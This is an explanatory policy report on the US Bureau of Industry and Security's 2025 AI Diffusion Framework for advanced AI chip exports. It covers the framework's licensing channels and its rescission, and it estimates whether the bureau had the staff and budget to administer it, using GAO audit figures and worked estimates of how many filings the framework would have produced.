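# Administrative capacity to run a worldwide AI chip licensing regime

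## The Bureau of Industry and Security and the 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of dual-use goods, such as radars and advanced semiconductors, which have both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Framework or AI Diffusion Rule. The framework would have required a US license by default to export advanced AI chips to any country, and it would have capped the computing power that more than a hundred countries could import. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that the bureau would not enforce the framework, and the bureau removed it from the regulations on November 19, 2026.

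### The bureau's two arms

The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025) describes a bureau that has historically worked through two arms. One of them, Export Administration, writes the rules, decides license applications and works out common controls with other governments. Its licensing officers refer applications to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a dispute process, and the bureau then records the decision.

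Export Enforcement's special agents have law enforcement authority and investigate suspected violations. Its staff also run end-use checks, in which they inspect a foreign buyer before the bureau grants a license or after the goods arrive. The bureau can add unreliable buyers to its Entity List. Exports to foreign parties on that list need a license, which the bureau usually refuses.

Licensing officers at the Bureau of Industry and Security approve AI chip sales based largely on what the parties declare, and enforcement staff must establish whether the chips stayed in the declared data center.

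GAO counted 585 funded positions in the whole bureau in fiscal year 2024. That total overstates the number of staff who could have worked on chip exports, because it includes a third office whose mission is separate from export controls. The office dates from fiscal year 2022 and protects US communications and technology supply chains from foreign adversaries.

### Licenses, exceptions and TPP

A license is the government's permission for a specific export, reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or transfer between parties inside a foreign country. The regulations also set a default decision, so reviewers grant a license under a "presumption of approval" and refuse it under a "presumption of denial" unless they have a reason to do otherwise.

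A license exception lets an exporter send a shipment without applying for a license if the shipment meets conditions set in the regulations. In the simplest case, the exporter decides for itself whether the shipment meets them. This reduces the work of licensing officers, but enforcement staff may have to check afterwards whether the exporter was right.

For AI chips, many of these conditions depend on total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of a chip's computing power. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiply-accumulate operation is the basic step of AI arithmetic, and the rate is doubled because each one contains a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, can perform about 495 trillion of these operations per second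 on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 16,000. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs about twice as fast and the bit length halves.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, which also works out to 16,000 each. For a group of chips, regulators add up the individual values. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains this "aggregate TPP".

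### What the framework would have done

Before the framework, the bureau required a license to export advanced chips to listed destinations. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of these destinations at approximately 40. Companies based in China, Macau or elsewhere in Country Group D:5, the regulatory list of countries under a US arms embargo, also needed a license wherever they took delivery, as did their foreign subsidiaries. A buyer in a country such as Mexico with no such parent could receive the chips without a license.

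The framework reversed this approach and made the license requirement for the chips worldwide. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes a "chokepoint" strategy that combined this requirement with multi-year quotas on the computing power most countries could build from the chips. The framework also controlled the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) of certain AI models.

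It sorted countries into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies, for which White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised no restrictions on chip sales. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, South Korea and Japan among them.
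- About 120 countries in the middle, under national caps on total TPP. Crouse (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden’s AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*, gives India, Switzerland and Mexico as examples. Applications for these destinations would have enjoyed a presumption of approval.
- Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which faced a presumption of denial.

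The worldwide license requirement formally applied to Japan as well as India, but a license exception released the allies from it. Another exception covered small orders, which would not have counted against the national caps. The White House estimated the limit for these orders at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which is about 27 million TPP at the H100's rating.

The framework covered the whole world mainly to prevent diversion, the movement of controlled items to a user or country without authorization. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, begins his explanation of the framework with the need to keep advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, adds that the framework also aimed to restrict China's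 access to computing power through offshore data centers. A list of forbidden destinations does little against either route, because the first sale goes to a permitted country and needs no license. With a worldwide requirement, the bureau could examine the buyer first, or at least set conditions on the sale.

The rule had a second purpose, which the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the world's AI market. That requires leverage over friendly buyers too, which a list aimed at adversaries does not provide.

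Oracle, a cloud company with a direct commercial stake, complained in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that the framework abandoned decades of practice built on a recognizable list of restricted countries, and that a worldwide license requirement departed from the government's own published threat assessments. Oracle was right about the change in method, whatever the merits of the security argument. The broad reach meant to catch diversion would also have left the bureau with many ordinary buyers to sort through.

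### From publication to rescission

The Biden administration released the framework on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. BIS (2025) published it in the Federal Register two days later (90 FR 4544). The rule took effect immediately, but BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) gave exporters until May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply. They had a full year to comply with three paragraphs of one supplement.

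Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced it was rescinding the framework. The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) describes the decision as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives Commerce's own reasons, which were that the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements" and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it.

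These reasons concern companies and diplomacy. Commerce did not claim in the announcement that the bureau lacked the people or systems to run the framework. The omission is weak evidence that the bureau had them, since officials who reject a rule on principle need not consider whether they could have administered it.

The word "rescission" was also premature, because the bureau had only promised to publish a regulation that would formalize the decision. Until it did, the framework's text remained in the regulations, although coverage such as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) treated the rule as gone. As part of its worldwide scheme, the framework had moved some older license requirements for chips to a different section, so an exporter could reasonably wonder whether the promise of non-enforcement covered those too.

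The bureau answered with guidance on May 31, 2026, more than a year after its announcement. According to the National Law Review (2026), the bureau confirmed that its November 2023 license requirement had never lapsed for companies based in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, even when the recipient was in Singapore or Malaysia. Non-enforcement covered only the framework's new destination-based requirements. The bureau pointed exporters to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. It also told bona fide data center operators that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

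The bureau formally rescinded the framework later than planned. Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that the bureau's regulatory plan scheduled the rescission for September 30, the end of the fiscal year. The rescinding rule (91 FR 74970; Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026) was published and took effect on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In the rule, the bureau stated that the framework "has never been enforced".

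The November rule removed the country groups, the caps and the controls on model weights. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it replaced the worldwide license requirement with more targeted controls, including new ones aimed at data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau still has the legal power to regulate chips around the world. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the bureau kept the full geographic scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which extends US jurisdiction to certain items made abroad with US technology.

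### What has to be inferred, and what can go wrong

Administrative capacity means the staff, money, data and legal powers an agency has for carrying out its rules on time and checking compliance. The question is whether, with what it had on May 15, 2025 or could realistically have added soon after, the bureau could have simultaneously decided applications without long delays, kept an accurate count of chips against the caps, and found out whether chips stayed where their owners had declared them.

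The framework has no operating record, so evidence of whether the bureau could have run it has to come from smaller tasks, such as licensing chips for some 40 destinations or inspecting buyers abroad. Extrapolating from these could overstate or understate the difficulty. The workload would not have grown in step with the number of countries, because the White House expected the small-order exception to cover the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders. But that majority is measured in orders, and a few very large data center purchases can contain more computing power than hundreds of university orders, so the cases left for review would have been the large and difficult ones. Keeping a running total against national caps was also new to chip controls, so past licensing figures are a poor guide to how well the bureau would have done it.

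A poor result on a smaller task can also have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security may well have too few staff. GAO found that it processed 53 percent more license applications in 2023 than in 2013, while funded positions in Export Administration rose from 217 in 2013 to 218 in 2024. But GAO also warned that the bureau's workload counts don't include how long each task takes or how many people it needs.

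Some of the bureau's failures come from poor organization, and more money alone would not fix them. The bureau writes background reports on foreign buyers and stores them on a classified website that only a limited number of staff at other departments can open. Department of Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know when a report exists, because the bureau does not load it into the system they use to review applications. Hiring more analysts to write more reports would not solve this problem.

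The bureau's inaction can also be a political choice. In September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Miller & Chevalier report that the bureau suspended the rule less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China and moved the effective date to November 10, 2026. Staffing played no visible part in that decision. Such choices may not be the bureau's to make. When BIS (2026) announced the rule that ended the framework, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it.

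Real cases are often harder to sort. Miller & Chevalier list heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the factors that slowed license processing during 2025 and early 2026. Turnover reduces resources, but political decisions or bad management can cause it. The year-long wait for guidance on the older license requirements also has more than one possible explanation. The bureau may have had too few people to write the guidance, or its leaders may have preferred to say little while they worked on a replacement.

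The causes also reinforce one another. GAO found that the bureau had made no bureau-wide, long-term workforce plan since 2016, which bureau officials partly blamed on "volatility in the fiscal environment." GAO replied that such a plan would put the bureau in a better position to justify its funding requests. When an unsteady budget keeps an agency from planning, and the lack of a plan weakens its case for a larger budget, its resource and organizational problems are very difficult to separate.

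## The filings and decisions the framework would have created

The worldwide license requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as some gaming cards, could still go to most countries under an older exception. A seller of data center chips would have had to use one of several channels. Some would have required a government decision before the chips were exported. Others would have required no decision but produced certificates and reports, which would have been useful only if somebody read them.

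### Sales to allied companies

If a Japanese cloud company had ordered H100s for a data center in Osaka, its supplier would have used License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). This exception was open to buyers in the 18 allied destinations if the buyer and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in one of them or in the United States. An Indian company's subsidiary in Osaka would not have qualified.

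The supplier tells each buyer how the regulations classify the chips and obtains one signed certificate from it. In the certificate, the buyer promises not to put the chips to prohibited uses and not to pass them to companies from outside the allied group without the bureau's permission. It also promises not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced AI models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations). The supplier emails the certificate to the bureau before the first shipment, but only if the buyer's cumulative total reaches 253 million TPP, or about 15,800 H100s.

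The bureau has no application to approve here, and below that threshold it might never see the certificate. Its work is to check later whether the buyer's parent is an allied company and whether a cloud provider knows who is renting its chips. The rule set no schedule for those checks.

A separate manufacturing exception let private companies receive chips for development, production or storage in most countries. It relied almost entirely on records the companies kept themselves. They had to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and update the figures at least every six months, but they did not routinely have to submit those records.

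### Small orders

A Brazilian university that wanted 300 H100s, or 4.8 million TPP, would have relied on License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), which allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year. The supplier would first have needed a certificate that the university had not used up its limit. Because the order exceeded 3.2 million TPP (200 H100s), the supplier would also have had to notify the bureau before shipping, then email it a copy of the certificate within 30 days of the export. If the university reached its limit, it would have had to email the bureau itself.

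The Bureau of Industry and Security does not approve these shipments, but it would have to check the yearly total afterwards, and the paperwork is badly suited to that. Under its *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the limit applies to the ultimate parent that owns the chips and covers shipments from every seller. Two subsidiaries of one group therefore share a limit, and a seller cannot see what its competitors have shipped. The certificate could have supplied the missing information, but its template requires only a general description of the chips and their classification, not a quantity.

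The template also omits a promise that the Bureau of Industry and Security described in its explanation of the rule, that the new order would not take the buyer over 26.9 million TPP. It contains only the other promise, that the buyer had not yet received that amount. A buyer that had already received 26 million TPP could truthfully sign it for an order of another 10 million. The shipment would still break the rule, but the bureau would have to discover this from shipping data. Exporters would have marked small-order shipments with a separate code in the Automated Export System, the government's electronic filing system, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to the system's users.

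The exception also did not cover sales through distributors or transfers inside a country. If the university bought from a local reseller that already had the chips in Brazil, the sale was an in-country transfer and needed a license, even for a single server.

### Validated end users

Large data center operators could ask for approval in advance. The framework split the existing data center program into two authorizations:

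- Companies from the United States and the allied destinations could apply to become universal validated end users (UVEUs). One authorization let them build data centers anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
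- Companies from nearly everywhere else could apply to become national validated end users (NVEUs), with a limit for each company in each country. It rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 (about 39,600 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 316,500). The bureau set these figures to keep each company roughly 12 months behind the largest training clusters.

The owner of the chips applies for the authorization. If a different company operates them, both companies need it, so one data center can produce two applications. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the government's procedures, the information required from data center applicants includes plans for cybersecurity, logging and personnel security, a calculation of the computing power each use requires, and a description of the network and its suppliers. The same document assigns the decision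 to an End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and on which State, Defense and Energy also have seats. Approval requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can block an application.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions, an applicant could become an NVEU only after its government had made an arrangement with the United States. U.S. officials would have had to negotiate these arrangements country by country.

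The conditions run to 19 numbered paragraphs and would have required varied checks. For example, data centers had to meet the security standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. Their server areas could have no windows and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators could have no ties to foreign military users of concern and had to eliminate their reliance on Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment.

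The ownership rules required operators to report equity stakes held by companies based in China or another D:5 country. For companies listed on an allied stock exchange, the only exemption was for stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $100 billion, $1 million is a thousandth of one percent. A large public company may not know all its shareholders of that size, and the bureau would have had no easy way to check what it reported.

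Approval also started a calendar of filings:

- On February 1 and August 1, a count of chips by facility, covering the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.
- Every year, an attestation from an accredited outside assessor that the data centers met the security standard.
- For UVEUs, notice 180 days before the first export to a new data center, and 60 days before moving chips between countries.
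- Within 30 days, a report of any theft, loss or tampering in transit.
- At any time, notice that the company no longer met a requirement.

Some of these filings could have required the bureau to make decisions. It could respond to a 60-day notice by requiring a license or adding conditions, so any notice could have become a new case. It would also have had to update the published list of approved sites for each new data center. Based on the program's earlier rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, operators might have had to report every six months who their current customers were and what each one used the computing power for. An outside assessor can confirm physical details, such as a server room having no windows, but the bureau would have to work out whether a customer is a front company, probably with help from the intelligence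 agencies.

Software would have done part of the routine checking. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* set up export codes for both authorizations, and the filing system would return an error if an exporter used the UVEU code for a barred country. The Bureau of Industry and Security was still developing further regulations and guidance for the data center scheme when it opened the scheme to applicants.

### Ordinary licenses

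A company that fitted none of these channels could apply for a license. Suppose a Mexican cloud provider without NVEU status wanted 5,000 H100s, or 80 million TPP. Its supplier would apply through the bureau's online system, state the total TPP and attach a purchase order or an equivalent firm contract. This requirement would make it harder for companies to reserve part of a country's quota for sales that might never happen. An order spread over three capped countries would need three applications. Licenses would generally last one year, so a data center built in stages would need repeat applications or extension requests.

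The bureau then decides the case with Defense, Energy and State. It presumes approval until the country reaches its cap of 790 million TPP, about 49,400 H100s for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that the policy is denial, but officers still have to read and refuse each new application. Before each decision, someone also has to know how much of the cap remains.

Applicants could ask for more than the cap allowed. The bureau could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if its government gave security assurances, and applicants who wanted this had to name the foreign officials US agencies should speak to. An application for chips could therefore require talks between governments. When the framework was published, the list of countries that had given such assurances was empty.

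### The official estimate of 800 filings

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to estimate how much work their forms create for the public. For the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 800 additional submissions, which it said would fit within totals already approved. It listed an average of 29.6 minutes for a submission through its online application system, 1.5 hours for a license exception filing, three minutes for an electronic export record and less than a minute for record-keeping.

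It did not calculate the total hours. At 29.6 minutes each, 800 submissions would take about 395 hours. At 1.5 hours each, they would take 1,200 hours, still well under one full-time employee's year.

Those are hours for companies, and the act does not require an estimate of how long the government will need to read the filings, so the figure is a poor guide to the bureau's workload. The bureau also did not break the 800 hours down by channel, and none of the four collections of information it cited is specific to validated end users, whose applications and audits would have been by far the heaviest filings. Its statement that license exceptions "rarely" require submissions may have been true of the older exceptions, but the small-order exception required a certificate by email after each export.

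The bureau's estimate of 800 submissions is also hard to reconcile with the White House's expectation that most chip orders would be small. If nine in ten orders were small and each produced one certificate, 800 submissions would include only 80 licensed orders, fewer than one for each capped country. Perhaps the bureau counted only license applications, in which case 800 is a reasonable guess. It is almost certainly too low as a count of everything the bureau would have received.

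### A worked estimate

The table below gives this report's estimate of filings in the first full year. Most of the inputs are assumptions because no official data exist for them, and they are deliberately modest in the low case and heavy in the high case. Both cases use 120 capped countries. Filings would vary widely around the averages, with far more from India than from Iceland.

| Filing | Low case | High case |
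|---|---|---|
| Licenses for large orders | 2 per country: 240 | The most the caps allow: 1,160 |
| Licenses for small sales through resellers | None: 0 | 20 per country: 2,400 |
| Licenses for US and allied companies' sites in capped countries | 1 for every two countries: 60 | 5 per country: 600 |
| Validated end-user applications | 20 | 150 |
| **Cases to decide** | **320** | **4,310** |
| Small-order certificates | 10 buyers per country, 2 shipments each: 2,400 | 50 buyers per country, 4 shipments each: 24,000 |
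| Advance notices of shipments of at least 3.2 million TPP | 1 shipment in 10: 240 | 1 shipment in 10: 2,400 |
| Notices that a buyer has reached its limit | 1 buyer in 20: 60 | 1 buyer in 20: 300 |
| Certificates from large allied buyers | 50 | 300 |
| Validated end users' reports and notices | 4 per company: 80 | 7 per company: 1,050 |
| **Papers to read** | **2,830** | **28,050** |

The 1,160 is calculated from the caps. An order that needs a license because of its size is larger than 26.9 million TPP, so at most 29 such orders fit under each country's three-year cap of 790 million. Across 120 countries, that is 3,480 orders in three years, or 1,160 a year. For each validated company, the table counts two chip reports and one security attestation a year, plus one notice in the low case and four in the high case.

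The bureau processed roughly 30,500 license applications in 2025. The cases to decide under the framework would have equaled about 1 percent of that total in the low estimate and 14 percent in the high estimate. The actual increase would have been somewhat smaller, because exporters to about 40 destinations already needed licenses for these chips and the 2025 total includes their applications.

Some filings would only have had to be read, and in the high case there would have been almost as many of these as applications in a year. They would have come by email, in a form that had to be retyped before anyone could total the figures. The bureau could have ignored them without delaying any shipments, but it would then have learned about most violations of the small-order limit only by accident.

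The results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that resellers could not use the small-order exception. Their sales make up more than half of the high case's decisions, and the total would have fallen from 4,310 to 1,910 if the bureau had let them use it. The second is the number of small shipments, which determines nearly all of the reading. The estimate leaves out inspections, negotiations with foreign governments and the framework's controls on model weights, which would have added license applications and requests for rulings on whether a model was covered.

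It also counts every case equally, which makes the framework look easier to administer than it would have been. An application to ship 40 servers counts the same as one to run data centers on three continents.

### Did the exceptions save work?

The framework's defenders, including the government that wrote it, argued that its exceptions would exempt most trade from licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that commerce in advanced chips would continue "largely unimpeded". Digital Policy Alert listed streamlined licensing among the rule's provisions.

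Critics saw the same exceptions as new obligations. Oracle had attacked the worldwide requirement behind them, and Commerce later cited the burden on companies when it dropped the framework. Gibson Dunn took no side, but its January 30, 2025 advice to clients fits the critics' account. The firm advised companies to start building the procedures they would need to win licenses or qualify for exceptions.

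Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Compared with a worldwide license requirement alone, the exceptions would have saved a great deal of work, because every small shipment in the table would otherwise have needed an application. But nearly every channel would have added work compared with the 2024 rules. Ordinary buyers in the allied countries and in at least 80 of the 120 capped countries had previously been able to buy chips without a license. The Osaka cloud company, which had signed nothing before, would have had to sign a certificate and police its own customers.

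The defenders' claim is plausible for the number of orders, although the estimate cannot prove it because it assumes many small buyers. The number of chips is a different matter, since in 2027 a single NVEU could have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as that country's entire cap. Most chips would therefore have moved without individual licenses only if the End-User Review Committee approved the largest buyers. According to the table, this would have taken between 20 and 150 decisions, each needing the agreement of four departments. A company whose application was refused or left undecided would have remained subject to the cap.

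Whether the validated program would have reduced paperwork also depends on the company. With ordinary licenses, a US cloud company with data centers in 20 capped countries would have needed at least one application per country per year, or 60 over three years. As a UVEU, it would have filed one application, six chip reports, three attestations and perhaps 20 notices of new sites, for a total of 30 filings and only one full review. An operator in a single country could have managed with three license applications over the same period if its orders fit under the cap. As an NVEU, it would have filed ten documents, and its government would have had to reach an arrangement with Washington. The program would therefore have suited a few very large companies, while a smaller operator's reason to join would have been to escape the cap.

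The critics' complaint about complexity holds up well for exporters, and some of the difficulty was avoidable because parts of the rule are inconsistent. In one paragraph on the allied exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security required sellers to submit every buyer's certificate before exporting, but a later paragraph limited this to buyers that reach 253 million TPP. Shipments to a US company's data center in India fell under two licensing policies. The company's nationality gave them a presumption of approval with no cap, while the location put them under India's cap. The rule's explanatory text favors nationality, but a cautious exporter would have wanted written confirmation. Read literally, part of the instruction for counting installed chips in validated end users' reports leaves out facilities in the capped countries, which matter most. This is probably a drafting error. Every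 such error produces requests for guidance that the bureau has to answer.

The framework's verification requirements are a stronger reason to think it was too much for the bureau than the number of applications. A 14 percent increase in applications would hurt an office with no spare staff, but it would be the same kind of problem as the growth of the previous decade. The bureau would also have had to verify parent companies, shareholders, cloud customers and yearly totals spread over many sellers.

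More information can also shorten a review. Under an existing procedure, sellers notify the bureau at least 25 days before sending certain less restricted chips to China. In the framework, the bureau asked them to add details such as memory bandwidth and the size of the computing cluster, and it expected faster processing and more approvals in the first round of review. This is plausible for files that an officer is already assigned to read, since an officer with a complete file does not have to write back and wait. But small-order certificates required no decision from the bureau, so more detailed ones would have helped only if it had people or software to go through them.

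The timing would also have made the bureau's work harder. Exporters would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, whether or not the committee had approved anyone. Until it did, large buyers in the capped countries would have needed ordinary licenses, and those applications would have competed for staff time with the first wave of validated end-user applications. The program would have reduced the bureau's workload only after its most demanding reviews were done.

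## Budget and staff

The Bureau of Industry and Security would have had to staff those reviews with its existing employees, because Congress gave it no more money in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024. The best count of those employees comes from the GAO audit, which Senator Chuck Schumer requested and GAO conducted from February 2024 to June 2025. The auditors took funding and position figures for fiscal years 2013 to 2024 from the bureau's annual budget submissions, compared them with its internal data, and resolved the differences with its officials. They also checked the funding figures against the appropriation laws.

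The figures are fairly reliable, but they count funded positions, including vacant ones. They also end in September 2024, so they don't reflect departures after the change of administration.

### Where the new positions went

The bureau's appropriation rose by about $97 million between 2013 and 2024, to $191 million, an increase of 104 percent, or 52 percent after inflation. The 2013 figure was a little low because Congress had cancelled $8.2 million of that year's money. About $58 million of the rise came in 2022 and 2023, when the bureau was enforcing new controls on Russia and setting up its technology supply-chain office.

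Funded positions rose from 403 to 585 over the same period. The supply-chain office received 104 of the 182 new positions, and Export Enforcement received 76, growing from 171 to 247. In the decade before the framework, the bureau's budget doubled, while Export Administration, which would have had to license chips worldwide, went from 217 positions to 218.

Export Administration may still have gained staff, even though its official size never changed. In 2022 Congress gave the bureau $22 million in emergency funding related to Ukraine, which it could spend on temporary staff but not on additional permanent positions. The bureau hired for 57 temporary positions and later moved 56 of the people into vacant permanent positions, 30 of them in Export Administration. Those 30 moves also mean that about one in seven of the office's positions needed filling during those two years.

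At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the bureau's 585 positions were vacant. Filling them all would have added 14 people to Export Administration (the licensing office), 19 to Export Enforcement and 18 to the supply-chain office. These numbers are similar, and GAO calls the vacancies evenly spread, but the supply-chain office lacked 17 percent of its staff and Export Administration only 6 percent.

### Applications per position

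The bureau processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. That was about 114 applications per Export Administration position in 2013 and 174 in 2023, an increase of 52 percent. The 2023 figure uses the 218 positions of fiscal 2024, which should be close enough because the number of positions changed little over the decade.

This ratio of 174 far understates a licensing officer's caseload, because many people in Export Administration never handle an application. If a third of the office did this work, each of them would have decided about 520 applications a year.

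The ratio also leaves out tasks that shrank. Companies asked the bureau to classify their products 5,577 times in 2013 and 3,700 times in 2023, and reviews of which agency had jurisdiction over an item fell from 1,203 to 191. Adding these tasks and rulings on whether a particular transaction needed a license to the applications gives 156 cases per position in 2013 and 208 in 2023. That is an increase of a third, compared with a half for applications alone. Some of the growth in applications came from firearms and related items such as rifle sights, which moved from the State Department's jurisdiction to Commerce's in 2020.

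The 2025 figure shows another weakness of the ratio, which drops to 140 based on about 30,500 applications. The count covers applications the bureau finished, so the ratio falls when the bureau slows down, and a growing backlog can look like spare capacity.

With those cautions, the ratio gives a rough estimate of the staff the framework would need. At the 2023 rate, the worked estimate of 320 to 4,310 decisions a year would have required between 2 and 25 positions. The upper figure is more than a tenth of Export Administration and well above its 14 vacancies. It is probably too low, because reviewing a validated end user takes far longer than reviewing an average application.

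Twenty-five positions is a small number for a federal department. Export Administration cost about $340,000 per position in 2024, so the 25 positions would have cost roughly $8.5 million a year, or 4 to 5 percent of the bureau's budget. Congress could easily have afforded this, but the bureau would have had to request the money and then recruit the staff.

### Tariffs and other duties

Export Administration has substantial work besides licensing, including treaty inspections, reviews of foreign investment in US companies, and a system that gives defense orders priority at factories, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. The office was also preparing to help run a program on American investment in China.

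Tariff work was the bureau's fastest-growing responsibility. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the bureau investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, and the president can then impose tariffs. The bureau listed eight groups of products under investigation in fiscal 2025, from cars and copper to lumber and semiconductors. By July 2026 it had launched more than a dozen investigations, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The bureau was also administering steel and aluminum tariffs and setting up a process for adding products to them.

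It is harder to show that this work took people away from licensing. Kessler referred to a "group" that administers Section 232, so the two staffs may be largely separate. But an investigation into semiconductor imports needs people who understand the chip industry, and senior officials have to oversee both Section 232 and licensing.

For fiscal 2026, the bureau planned a "leaner organization" within Export Administration that would concentrate on sensitive technologies and expand the tariff investigations. It also intended to save effort by cutting "unnecessary export license requirements", whereas the framework would have added license requirements.

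### Planning without a workload model

To request the right number of licensing officers, the bureau would need to know how long each kind of application takes. Its 2016 plan estimated these times as the basis for a budget strategy covering fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in the bureau's budget requests for those years. Bureau officials could not confirm whether anyone had used it after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

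Later efforts were narrower or less fully documented. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated the supply-chain office's staffing needs in 2021 but left out licensing and enforcement. In March 2024 Commerce produced a document that called for more enforcement and technical experts. The bureau said it based the numbers on a staffing model, but it did not include the model in the material it gave GAO. Officials also said that legal limits on federal spending often led them to request much less than they wanted, so the bureau's past requests are a poor guide to what it thought it needed.

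Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan. But the bureau had no estimate of the hours a data center review takes, so it could not have calculated how many reviewers the framework's validated end-user program required.

### Requests and appropriations since 2024

In May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying with the framework, the Trump administration asked for a much larger budget for fiscal 2026. The table shows how the administration would have divided the money and what has happened since. "Rest of the bureau" covers Export Administration, management and the supply-chain office.

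| Fiscal year | Whole bureau | Export Enforcement | Rest of the bureau | Enforcement's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million, 585 positions | $86 million, 247 positions | $105 million, 338 positions | 45% |
| 2026, requested | $303 million, 830 positions | $192 million, 473 positions | $111 million, 357 positions | 63% |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million, 299 positions | $113 million | 52% |
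| 2027, requested | $450 million, 1,077 positions | $301 million, 669 positions | $149 million, 408 positions | 67% |

Export Administration would have received $6 million and 19 positions from the $112 million increase requested for 2026. The positions were for specialists such as engineers and chemists, who would help agents by determining whether the goods in a case had needed a license and by testifying in court. The bureau already had 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 criminal investigators, or roughly one for every five, and it said the 19 new positions would maintain a similar ratio. But it also requested 193 new agents, which would have left one specialist for every 6.6 agents. The request therefore did not fully cover the extra work that more enforcement creates for Export Administration.

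The bureau could also justify hiring agents more easily than licensing officers. It calculated that its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each (26, according to another page of the same request), while comparable agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled 6 to 10. The new agents would have lowered the bureau's average to about 10. The bureau offered no such calculation for licensing officers and described Export Administration's workload as hard to estimate.

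Kessler defended the request before a House subcommittee in June 2025 as a matter of national security in the AI race (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The House Appropriations Committee's bill provided the full $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), while the Senate committee offered $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final amount was $235 million, which was $44 million more than the previous year and gave the administration about two-fifths of the increase it wanted (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*). Export Enforcement received about $36 million of the increase, which left around $8 million for everything else.

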